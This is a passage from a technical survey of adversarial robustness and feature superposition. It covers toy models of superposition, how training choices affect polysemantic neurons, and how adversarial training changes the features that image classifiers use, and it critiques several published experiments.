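If no classifier can withstand the attack on every training example, an adversarially trained one will fail on some of them. Suppose the strong coordinate in the linear example has the wrong sign on one example in ten. The weak coordinates still classify every example correctly, and below a radius of 0.1 adversarial training relies on them alone. Above 0.1 they get zero weight, as before, so the classifier depends on the strong coordinate and is right on 90% of clean examples, although an ordinary classifier could be right on all of them.

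At a radius of 0.8, the expected benefit of a small positive weight on the strong coordinate, $0.9(1-\epsilon)-0.1(1+\epsilon)=0.8-\epsilon$, reaches zero. That weight then becomes zero like the others, and the classifier gives every input the same score. For attacks with a limit on each coordinate, this happens whenever the radius exceeds the absolute value of the average of label times input on every coordinate. Li, Fang and colleagues prove that when the radius exceeds the largest margin, the adversarial loss has a single finite minimum, which also minimises the ordinary loss plus some multiple of the dual norm. Here the dual is the $L_1$ norm, so adversarial training becomes equivalent to an explicit $L_1$ penalty, which sets every weight to zero if it is strong enough.

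### When the optimiser favours the wrong norm

A classifier can also withstand the attack on every training example and still fail on new ones. Tsilivis and colleagues identify one cause, a mismatch between the attack and the optimiser. They study steepest descent, a family of methods that measure the size of each step in a chosen norm. With the $L_2$ norm it is gradient descent, and with the $L_1$ norm coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. They prove that for linear classifiers, adversarial training with steepest descent converges to the largest robust margin relative to the optimiser's norm.

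When an attack can change each coordinate only by a limited amount, solutions with a small $L_1$ norm would often generalise better, but gradient descent favours solutions with a small $L_2$ norm. The table compares the main terms in the bound on robust error, before division by twice the square root of the number of training examples. It assumes 10,000 coordinates and nonzero entries of size 1, and "sparse" means four nonzero entries.

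| True weights | Inputs | Small $L_1$ norm | Small $L_2$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Sparse | $18+4\epsilon$ | $4+200\epsilon$ |
| Sparse | Dense | $18+4\epsilon$ | $200+200\epsilon$ |
| Dense | Sparse | $44{,}500+10{,}000\epsilon$ | $200+10{,}000\epsilon$ |
| Dense | Dense | $44{,}500+10{,}000\epsilon$ | $10{,}000+10{,}000\epsilon$ |

In the first row, the $L_2$ solution has the better bound without an attack, but the $L_1$ solution overtakes it at an attack radius of only 0.07. In the third row, the $L_2$ solution has the better bound at every radius, so matching the optimiser to the attack is not always the right choice. These bounds are upper limits on the error, so they can mislead. In simulations with dense weights and dense inputs, the two optimisers generalised similarly without an attack. Under attack, when training data were scarce, the gap between training and test accuracy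 was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. One would not expect this difference from the bounds in the last row.

The mismatch matters less when the radius is close to the largest the training data allow, because every norm then leads to the same solution. In the original linear example, coordinate descent would put all the weight on the strong coordinate even without an attack, and gradient descent does so at a radius of 0.1 or more.

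Changing the architecture can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. Tsilivis and colleagues write each weight of a linear classifier as a difference of two squares, $w_i=a_i^2-b_i^2$, and train $a$ and $b$ by gradient descent. This model can represent the same functions as the plain linear classifier, but training favours a small $L_1$ norm of $w$, as it does for the diagonal networks in the section on penalties. The theorem guarantees only a KKT point, but in the simulations the model generalised much better under attack than the plain classifier.

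No theorem yet identifies the right norm for a deep network. In small tests on handwritten digits, training with only the sign of each gradient made fully connected networks more robust than gradient descent did, but made convolutional networks less robust.

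## Small models built to show superposition: changing the training and counting features

To make a network's features countable, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built one whose inputs are the features.

### The toy model

The model squeezes $n$ features into $m<n$ dimensions and then tries to recover them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training lowers $\sum_i I_i(x_i-x_i')^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

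Elhage and colleagues trained the model, with two dimensions, on five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. A model without the ReLU would do this at any sparsity. At 80% sparsity, the model represented four features, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

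The smallest case, with two equally important features and one dimension, shows why sparsity matters. Each feature is active with probability $p$. The model can represent the first feature and always output the average for the second, which gives an expected error of $p/3-p^2/4$. Or the features can share the dimension, with $W=(1,-1)$ and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exact, because the false reading on the other is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Errors occur only when both are active, so the expected error is $p^2/3$. At $p=1$ sharing gives the larger error, 0.33 against 0.08, but at $p=0.1$ it gives 0.003 against 0.031. The two errors are equal at $p=4/7$, and Elhage and colleagues found that trained models also switch abruptly from one arrangement to the other.

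In a pentagon, the false readings on neighbouring features are positive, so the ReLU lets them through. A negative bias can remove them, but it also lowers the true readings, so the model lengthens its feature vectors slightly to compensate.

#### The count

The squared length of $W_i$ is close to 1 if the model represents feature $i$ and close to 0 if it does not. The sum of all the squared weights, $\|W\|_F^2$, is therefore roughly the number of features represented, and dividing it by the number of dimensions, $m$, gives the number of features per dimension. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, this ratio stayed at 1 over a wide range of sparsity and then at 2 over another, where the model represents features in opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues also measure how much of a dimension each feature receives. Their measure is equivalent to $\|W_i\|^4/\sum_j(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$,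 which is $1/2$ in an opposite pair and $2/5$ in a pentagon.

Features per dimension is a convenient but crude measure. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that it was designed for equally important features. It also cannot distinguish fewer features from weaker ones. With 20 dimensions, 30 features of squared length 1 and 100 features of squared length 0.3 both give 1.5 features per dimension.

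### How a penalty changes the count

The toy model uses each weight twice, to compress and to recover, so a squared penalty on $W$ is a linear penalty on each feature's strength, $s_i=\|W_i\|^2$. As in the section on penalties, this removes weak items altogether. If we ignore interference and the bias, a feature that is active with probability $p$ adds $\tfrac p3(1-s)^2+\lambda s$ to the objective. This term is lowest at $s=1-3\lambda/(2p)$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.01$, a feature that is active 10% of the time has a strength of 0.85, and one that is active 1% of the time has a strength of zero.

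Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, observed this in trained models with 1,000 features, some much more frequent than others, and between 10 and 100 dimensions. They varied the weight decay from 1 to $-1$, where a negative value pushes every feature vector towards length 1, and counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than one half. With strong decay, the models represented about as many features as they had dimensions. With weak or negative decay, they represented nearly all 1,000 and had lower loss. The decay was applied with a version of AdamW, so the formula above is only a rough guide to where the cut-off falls. The count should depend little on the one-half threshold, because the lengths clustered near 0 and 1.

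### Equal loss, different neurons

Rotating this model's hidden space leaves every output unchanged, so no feature is tied to a particular neuron. A ReLU on the hidden layer removes this freedom to rotate, and we can then count how many features each neuron responds to. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic, and they make it harder to interpret a network one neuron at a time.

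Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, showed that training can reach solutions with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, which respond to essentially one feature each. They projected 512 features into 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix and trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. About eight features were active in each example. They then switched on the features one at a time and divided each neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if this ratio exceeded 0.999.

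Jermyn and colleagues first changed only the learning rate. All the networks reached the same loss, but those trained with low rates had many neurons that responded to a large fraction of the features. In the network trained with the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one single-meaning neuron, five had two, and the last four had neurons that were nearly single-meaning. They think, without much confidence, that these solutions are separate minima with no path of equal loss between them, because the number of single-meaning neurons would otherwise have kept changing after the loss levelled off.

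The single-meaning neurons had moderately negative biases and the others had slightly positive ones, so Jermyn and colleagues tried starting every bias near $-1$. At first no neuron fired and there was no gradient, so they applied a little weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly raised them towards zero until neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the network finished at a minimum of the plain loss. Networks trained this way had mostly single-meaning neurons at every learning rate, with a comparable or slightly lower loss. A plausible reason is that, as the bias rises, the first inputs to activate a neuron contain the features it already matches best, and the neuron then learns only from those inputs.

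At its best setting, an L1 penalty on the activations gave about as many single-meaning neurons as starting training with negative biases. Unlike the penalty, which changes which solutions are minima, the negative initial biases change only which minimum training finds. An analyst who knew the objective, data and architecture but not the initial biases could not have predicted what the neurons would look like.

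However, the negative start slightly increased the loss in networks with 256 to 512 neurons, too few for every feature to have its own neuron with some left over. It also became less effective as more features were active at once, and hardly any single-meaning neurons were left when the typical example had about twice as many active features as input dimensions. When the task was to compute absolute values, the negative start worked only with slower bias decay or a higher learning rate. Even the cleanest networks kept a block of neurons that responded to many features and mainly applied a linear correction to the output. This block always had slightly more neurons than there were input dimensions (33 for 32, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128), and Jermyn and colleagues could not explain why.

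#### Sharing a neuron by accident

A neuron can also come to represent several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, trace this to random initialisation. A neuron may happen to have the strongest connection to two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, and training then strengthens both connections. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), they established this mechanism in simplified settings where every feature could have had its own direction, and also observed it in trained models. Either regularisation that encourages sparse activations or noise in the neurons can keep both features on the same neuron.

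In a toy model with a spare dimension, an L1 penalty on the activations can keep two features on the same neuron even though another is unused. Suppose the features start with opposite signs, at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. If they never occur together, the ReLU sets the false negative outputs to zero, so there is no error for moving them to reduce. If they sometimes occur together, turning the second feature by a small angle $\theta$ towards the unused neuron lowers the error in proportion to $\theta^2$. But the penalty rises in proportion to $\theta$, because the feature now activates two neurons. For small enough angles, the penalty rises by more than the error falls, so the features stay where they happened to start.

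If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron, and half of those pairs would have opposite signs. The data would determine how many of these pairs survived training. The more often two features occur together, the more sharing a neuron increases the loss, and the easier it is for ordinary training noise to separate them. This may be why the same kind of penalty increased the number of single-meaning neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' experiments rather than reducing it, since each of their examples had eight active features.

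Given this result, a neuron with two meanings is not evidence that the network has run out of dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* sets a stricter test, which is to recover more features from the layer than it has dimensions.

### Overlap as an opening for attack

Overlapping directions make the toy model easier to attack, because an attacker can raise one feature's reading by nudging every feature that overlaps with it. If we ignore the ReLU and the bias, an attack of length $\delta$ can raise the reading of feature $i$ by $\delta\,\|W^\top W_i\|$. This is $\delta$ without superposition, and $\delta\sqrt{n/m}$ when $n$ directions of length 1 are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the change is 2.2 times as large as without superposition, and its square is five times as large.

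The square is proportional to features per dimension, and Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to attack closely tracked features per dimension. They limited attacks to 10% of the average input length. As superposition formed, the model became more than three times as vulnerable as one without it. They also briefly tried training the model on attacks against a randomly chosen feature. This reduced superposition, but removing it completely took attacks of 80% of the input length.

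Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, ran both experiments with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. Their attack adds a little noise to the input and takes one step along the gradient, with the step's length set to 10% of the input's length. They trained 30 ordinary models at densities (the probability that a feature is active) from 1 to 0.1, then trained a second set for 150,000 training steps on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs.

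In the ordinary models, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. The adversarially trained models had fewer features per dimension at a given sparsity and were less vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis compared overlaps directly in only one pair of models, where the ordinary model had about twice the mean interference of the robust one. They describe their work as the first demonstration that robustness controls superposition, which is fair except for the brief trial by Elhage and colleagues. They also report indirect evidence from an image classifier.

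The second experiment is more convincing because adversarial training can be compared with ordinary training on the same data, whereas changing sparsity changes the data as well as the superposition. It is less clear what adversarial training did to the features. The measure is a sum of squared weights, so it would fall whether the robust models dropped some features or kept them all at lower strength. The robust models were also harder to attack than their features per dimension would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others with the same total.

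### Are the dropped features the non-robust ones?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) counted the features individually, using the same 100 features, 20 dimensions and training procedure. A feature counted as dropped if its vector was shorter than 0.01. In a first experiment, where all features were alike, the adversarially trained model dropped more of them than the ordinary one at each of four sparsity levels (0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90).

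In a second experiment, Elimadi decided beforehand which features would be robust. He multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2, reasoning that a small perturbation can wipe out a weak feature but not a strong one. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels. The ordinary model dropped none at 0.88 and 0.90. He concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by abandoning non-robust features, which leaves fewer to represent.

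The match is perfect, but the choice of 6.0 and 0.2 makes almost any other result unlikely. The loss depends on squared values, so a strong feature counts 900 times as much as a weak one, and all 70 weak features together make up only 0.26% of the total squared signal. The attack is also large compared with the weak features. Its length is about 0.9 to 1.4, which is 10% of the length of an input made up almost entirely of strong features, while no weak feature exceeds 0.2. In a typical example, all the active weak features combined have a length of 0.5 to 0.7, so the attack could erase them all at once. Active strong features are at least 4.7, well above the attack's length.

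Models also drop unimportant features without any attack. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) found that the best way to use limited dimensions is often to leave out the features that matter least to the loss. The ordinary models at 0.88 and 0.90 are therefore the important comparison. They kept the weak features, so the attack must have made the difference. The low threshold is still a concern, because a vector of length 0.02 counts as kept although it returns only 0.0004 of its feature's value. Liu, Liu and Gore would not have counted anything shorter than 0.5.

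Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently drops more features, so they were not an independent sample either. He reports that both kinds of model drop most features at sparsities of 0.7 and below, and keep them all at 0.98 and above. His explanation is therefore untested over much of the full sparsity range.

In the first experiment, all 100 features had the same strength and frequency, so none was less robust than another by design, yet adversarial training still dropped more of them. The effect evidently does not require a separate class of non-robust features. A better test would use features whose strengths differ by a factor of two or three, set the attack size between those strengths, and check whether the boundary between kept and dropped features moves as the attack size changes.

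#### The interference measurements

Elimadi also argues that the dropped features were the ones that interfered most. He prints the formula for interference as $WW^\top$ with its diagonal set to zero. With 20 dimensions and 100 features, this is a 20 by 20 matrix whose rows stand for dimensions, so it cannot give a total for each feature. The overlaps between features are in $W^\top W$, which is 100 by 100. His description refers to feature columns, so the formula may be only a misprint.

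A more serious problem is that he scaled the vectors to the same length before measuring their overlaps. A dropped feature has a vector of almost zero length, so scaling it up gives full weight to a direction that has almost no effect on the model. He also takes the kept features' totals, which cluster near $-1$, as a sign of opposite pairs, but each vector in any set of unit vectors that sum to zero has a total of $-1$. In a pentagon, for example, each feature has two overlaps of 0.31 and two of $-0.81$. The evidence that adversarial training dropped the weak features is much stronger than the evidence that interference was the reason.

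### From reconstruction to classification

All these adversarial training experiments used models that copy their inputs, which Elimadi acknowledges is far from classification. In his model, the correct output is the clean input, even though the model receives the attacked version. A model that copied the attacked input perfectly would therefore be wrong by the full size of the attack. Adversarial training can thus suppress small features in a model's output even if they don't overlap with any others. Without a comparison model that has a dimension for every feature, we cannot tell how much of the effect involves superposition.

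A classifier also uses weak features differently from a reconstruction model. In the linear example of the previous section, 100 weak coordinates together supplied half the margin, and they kept some of their weight under a small enough attack. That cannot happen in reconstruction, where each feature is its own target and a hundred weak features never reduce the loss by more than the sum of their separate contributions. But a classifier can discard any feature that does not help predict the label without increasing its loss, while a reconstruction model's loss rises with every feature it drops. We therefore cannot use the number of features that a robust toy model keeps to predict how many a robust classifier would keep.

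*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers directly but leaves adversarial training to future work. In its artificial task, each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network has to pass this information through fewer dimensions than there are classes. The researchers recalculate the sums after each attack and count it as successful only if the network's answer changes and the correct answer does not.

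For a network that encodes inputs with $W_e$ and reads class $c$ along $w_c$, the most efficient attack from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to $W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$. It alters the inputs of every class whose direction overlaps with $w_k-w_j$, including classes unrelated to $j$ or $k$. Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. In a linear network, such agreement is almost guaranteed, because the predicted direction is the gradient that the search follows.

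Their other experiments are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any strength they tried. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change its inputs. They also tested whether attacks made for one network worked on another trained from a different random start. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. This rose to 33% when inputs came in correlated pairs, and to 98% when the correlations placed all the classes in a fixed order around a circle. Like Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixtures, these results trace transfer to structure in the data that separately trained networks share.

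#### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how much the attack would change the score of every class except the original one and the one the model wrongly chose. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

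Attacks still succeeded at the full width, where the overlaps predicted little about them. Superposition among the classes is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only cause, as Stevinson and colleagues stress. The narrowest layer also cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 59%.

Stevinson and colleagues found a similar pattern with no narrow layer when they increased weight decay. The activations had 384 dimensions, but with a decay of 0.1, 29 dimensions were enough to account for 95% of their variance, and the correlation between attacks and overlaps was 0.14. With a decay of 2.0, six dimensions were enough and the correlation was 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerability in this way. But the correlation measures how closely attacks follow the overlaps, not how easily they succeed, so testing the warning requires directly comparing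 robust accuracy at each level of decay.

Weight decay appears to have opposite effects in the two kinds of model. It reduced superposition in Liu, Liu and Gore's toy model but increased overlap between classes in the image classifier. This is probably because the toy model had a fixed number of dimensions and could reduce its weights only by dropping features, while the classifier must keep all ten classes and so reduces its weights by using fewer dimensions, which pushes the classes closer together. To tell whether strong weight decay made a network's features overlap more or less, an analyst also needs to know which features the task allows the network to drop.

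## Image classifiers trained with and without attacks

Unlike with a toy model, researchers cannot count how many features an image classifier keeps, because nobody has a list of the features in a photograph. The first comparisons of ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers relied instead on accuracy, pictures of what the networks responded to, and training sets altered to contain only some features. Later studies used sparse autoencoders, and the results of two of them seem to conflict on whether adversarial training reduces superposition.

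### The cost in accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports results for classifiers trained with a range of attack radii. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for attacks that may change each pixel value by a few levels on a 0–255 brightness scale.

| Attack radius | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary network under the same attack |
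|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 levels | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8 levels | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

The ordinary network classified 92.2% of the clean images correctly, almost 13 points more than the network trained to resist the largest attack. Training instead on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images raised clean accuracy by about five points but lowered accuracy under attack by four. On handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by at most two points, and increased it when there were few training examples.

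Tsipras and colleagues prove that on some data every classifier faces this trade-off between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack. Their data resemble the linear example used earlier, with one strong coordinate that matches the label 95% of the time and many weak, noisy ones that together predict it almost perfectly. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of clean inputs. The strong coordinate is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, so when the coordinates disagree it must usually give the label the weak ones indicate. An attacker can shift every weak coordinate until it looks as it would for the opposite label. An input whose strong coordinate is right then looks exactly like one of the 5%, and the classifier gets it wrong at least four times in five. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%, however much data it trained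 on.

The trade-off also appears among networks that differ in architecture. *A.I. Robustness*, a 2022 survey, cites multiple studies that found it, and *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) measured it across 18 existing classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs usually divided into 1,000 classes. According to the paper's fitted formula for attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the change needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy is about a third as large as the change needed to fool one with 60% accuracy. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) reports the same exception for small training sets that Tsipras and colleagues saw on digits.

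But how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy depends on the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds the robust one without losing clean accuracy. A drop in clean accuracy therefore suggests that adversarial training has removed useful features, but the features may have changed even if accuracy does not drop.

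### Gradients that people can read

To find out which pixels mattered to each network, Tsipras and colleagues calculated how the loss changes with each pixel and displayed the result as an image, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. These gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed the object's edges and outlines for adversarially trained ones.

Tsipras and colleagues then attacked the networks with changes to the images much larger than those used in training, up to 50 times as large on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. Images altered to fool an ordinary network still looked like noisy copies of the originals. Images altered to fool the robust networks took on visible characteristics of another class, and often looked like members of it. The researchers judged this by eye, without a numerical score, and called the experiments exploratory.

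Ilyas and colleagues offer an explanation in a simple model. Two classes have averages $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how inputs vary around those averages. The gradient of the best classifier points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it emphasises coordinates that vary little, even if they differ no more between the classes than the others do. Training against attacks of limited length makes the classifier behave as if each coordinate varied more. If $\Sigma$ is diagonal, a variance $s$ is replaced by

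$$\frac{s}{2}+c+\sqrt{cs+\frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where $c$ grows with the attack radius. Take $\mu=(1,1)$ with variances 1 and 0.01. The ordinary gradient is proportional to $(1,100)$ and depends almost entirely on the second coordinate. With $c=1$, the variances become 2.62 and 1.11, and the second coordinate has only 2.4 times the weight of the first. The cosine between the gradient and $\mu$ rises from 0.71 to 0.93, which means that the gradient looks more like the difference between an average member of each class.

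In this model, an attack of limited length changes the classifier's direction, whereas it leaves the largest-margin direction of a linear classifier unchanged. The results differ because Ilyas and colleagues fit the means and variances by maximum likelihood instead of maximising the margin. Their proof compares only the worst possible choices of $\mu$, so it does not guarantee a more readable gradient for every pair of classes.

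### Training sets with only some of the features

Readable gradients suggest that adversarial training changes which features a network uses, but they don't show whether the discarded features were useful. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by changing the training images while keeping the training method the same.

They call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label $y$, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change to the input:

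$$\mathbb E\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0 .$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and non-robust. Ordinary training does not penalise the network for using such a feature, because the loss depends only on how well the network predicts the labels of clean images.

#### Keeping the robust features

Ilyas and colleagues trained a robust network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took another image at random, adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the original, and gave the adjusted image the original's label. The random image's features had no connection with that label, so the new set contained mainly the features that the robust network used. They built a control set in the same way from an ordinary network.

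They then trained new networks on each set, without attacks, and tested them on the original test images. In this experiment the limit is on the total length of the attack. A length of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about 0.9% of its range.

| Training | Clean | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
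| Ordinary, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Removing features from the data therefore produced a moderately robust network without adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues had found something similar with a linear classifier that distinguishes fives from sevens. Training it only on the pixels most strongly correlated with the label made it more robust than a classifier adversarially trained on every pixel.

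Networks trained on the robust set had less than a third of the original network's robustness at the larger radius, so the set was an imperfect filter. It also depended on the network used to build it and might have carried over other things that network had learned. The results were the same when the new networks had a different architecture, so the images probably did not simply encode the first network's weights.

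#### Keeping only the non-robust features

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues attacked an ordinary network by altering each image slightly so that the network would assign it to a chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. A photograph of a cat might be labelled "dog" after a change too small for a person to notice, so the whole training set looked mislabelled to people.

Networks trained on these images still did well on the original, correctly labelled test set. When the researchers chose the new labels at random, accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on the version of ImageNet with broad classes. In a harder experiment, they replaced each label with the next one in a fixed order, so a network that learned from what a person could see in the images would have scored close to zero on the test set. The networks instead scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10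 and 64.4% on the ImageNet version.

The fixed order also deals with an objection to the random labels. Gabriel Goh, in a reply cited by Ilyas and colleagues, found that the attacks add a small amount of robust signal for the new class and that a network can gain some accuracy from it. With the fixed order, that signal would have to outweigh the much stronger robust signal for the original class.

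Some adversarial examples are peculiar to one network, so the experiments don't show that every attack uses predictive features. In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed attacks that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and networks trained on the resulting images did not learn to classify real ones. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but their results suggest that shared features explain why other attacks transfer. Among the five architectures they tested, attacks on the original network most often fooled those that learned most from the mislabelled images.

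They argue from these experiments that researchers cannot get explanations that are both readable and faithful without changing how the network is trained. If the network relies on patterns that people cannot recognise, an explanation in terms of ears and tails may be readable, but it will leave out part of what the network uses.

#### Later readings of the mislabelled images

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that these features predict the labels of real images and are not noise from one training set. It also describes an experiment in which, for most of the adversarial images, people guessed the computer's label at rates well above chance. So people may perceive some of these patterns, even if they would not use them to name the object.

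Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the experiment in terms of superposition. They suggest that an attack combines many useful features whose directions overlap with the target's, and that a new network can learn from this combination. This may explain how the original network came to respond to the perturbation, but an overlap inside one network cannot by itself enable another network to classify real photographs. The perturbation must also contain something that predicts the labels in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues claim. The dense mixtures of Allen-Zhu and Li would fit both accounts, because each small component of a mixture correlates with the label.

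### Recovering an image from its activations

If a network's activations preserve what a person sees, it should be possible to reconstruct a recognisable image from them. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that they could approximately reconstruct images from the activations of robust networks. They could also display individual features and manipulate them directly in an image.

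Ilyas and colleagues used the same kind of inversion to build their training sets, which show how ordinary networks differ from robust ones. When they started from random noise and matched a robust network's activations, the resulting images resembled the originals, but they did not when the activations came from an ordinary network. When they started from another photograph and matched an ordinary network's activations, the result still looked more like the starting photograph than the one whose activations it matched. Two images can therefore look entirely different to a person and produce almost the same activations in an ordinary network's last hidden layer.

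This makes pictures of a robust network's features more trustworthy, because in an ordinary network an image optimised to activate a feature may do so through patterns people can't see. But inversion uses the whole layer at once, and a layer could preserve everything visible in an image while spreading each feature over many neurons. Invertibility therefore doesn't imply that individual neurons have single meanings or that features don't overlap.

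### Better reconstruction in robust networks

Gorton and Lewis looked directly for a change in superposition, using ResNet18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with attack radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5, measured by total length. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations so that differences in size would not affect the result, then trained SAEs on the output of each of the network's four main stages, with dictionaries eight times as large as the layer. The SAEs in their main comparison keep only the $k$ most active entries for each input, with $k$ set to 8, 16 or 32.

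At every value of $k$, the SAEs rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence of less superposition, since more features and more interference should both make a layer harder to rebuild. They could not think of any other change that would lower the error.

Adversarial training could improve a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction by reducing the number of features active on each image, without changing how much their directions overlap. Suppose two layers have no superposition, because every feature has a direction at right angles to the others. In one layer 8 features are active on each image, and in the other 16, all equally strong. An SAE limited to 8 active entries per image can rebuild the first layer perfectly, but it misses half the squared signal in the second. Adversarial training might, for example, remove a weak texture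 feature that responds slightly to most images.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the SAE entries active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage, an average of 126 were active on clean images, 128 after an attack with a single gradient step and 351 after a stronger attack with many steps. In the first layer, the averages were 36, 46 and 40. They argue that the strong attack activates many overlapping features, and that the effect builds up through the network. This fits their hypothesis, but a strong attack on the class scores should disturb the last stage most even if their hypothesis is wrong. An SAE may also need more entries to reconstruct activations unlike those it was trained on.

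### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used SAEs but measured how evenly the activity is spread over the dictionary. If $z_{i,s}$ is the activation of entry $i$ on sample $s$, the share of entry $i$ and the number of effective features are

$$p_i=\frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j\sum_s |z_{j,s}|},\qquad F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

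If four entries have equal shares, $F=4$. If one has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, $F$ is about 2.6, because the weaker entries count for less. Superposition is measured by dividing $F$ by the number of neurons, so with two neurons the second example has about 1.3 effective features per neuron.

On toy models with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with superposition calculated from the weights. The absolute count depends on the SAE's dictionary size and penalty, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks measured in the same way. The measure also does not directly measure overlap. If two features share one neuron and eight other neurons are unused, $F$ is at most 2 for nine neurons, yet the two features interfere.

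#### More features in some networks, fewer in others

Bereska and colleagues trained networks against attacks of different radii, and also varied the number of classes, the difficulty of the images and the width of the network. They used MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing, which are harder to classify) and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training had opposite effects in different settings.

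| Networks and task | Change in effective features |
|---|---|
| Two classes, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | rose, to as much as twice the original number |
| Three classes | often rose under weak attacks, then fell below the original number under strong ones |
| Ten classes | fell by up to 60%, mostly in early layers |
| One hidden layer with 8 units or filters, MNIST | fell at every number of classes |
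| One hidden layer with 512 units or 64 filters, MNIST | rose, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | fell by up to 50% in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late ones |

The results shifted further towards a loss of features on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. In ResNet-18, the increase in features in late layers shrank as the network became narrower and disappeared at a quarter of the normal width. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity gain features that help them resist attacks, while networks with little spare capacity lose some features.

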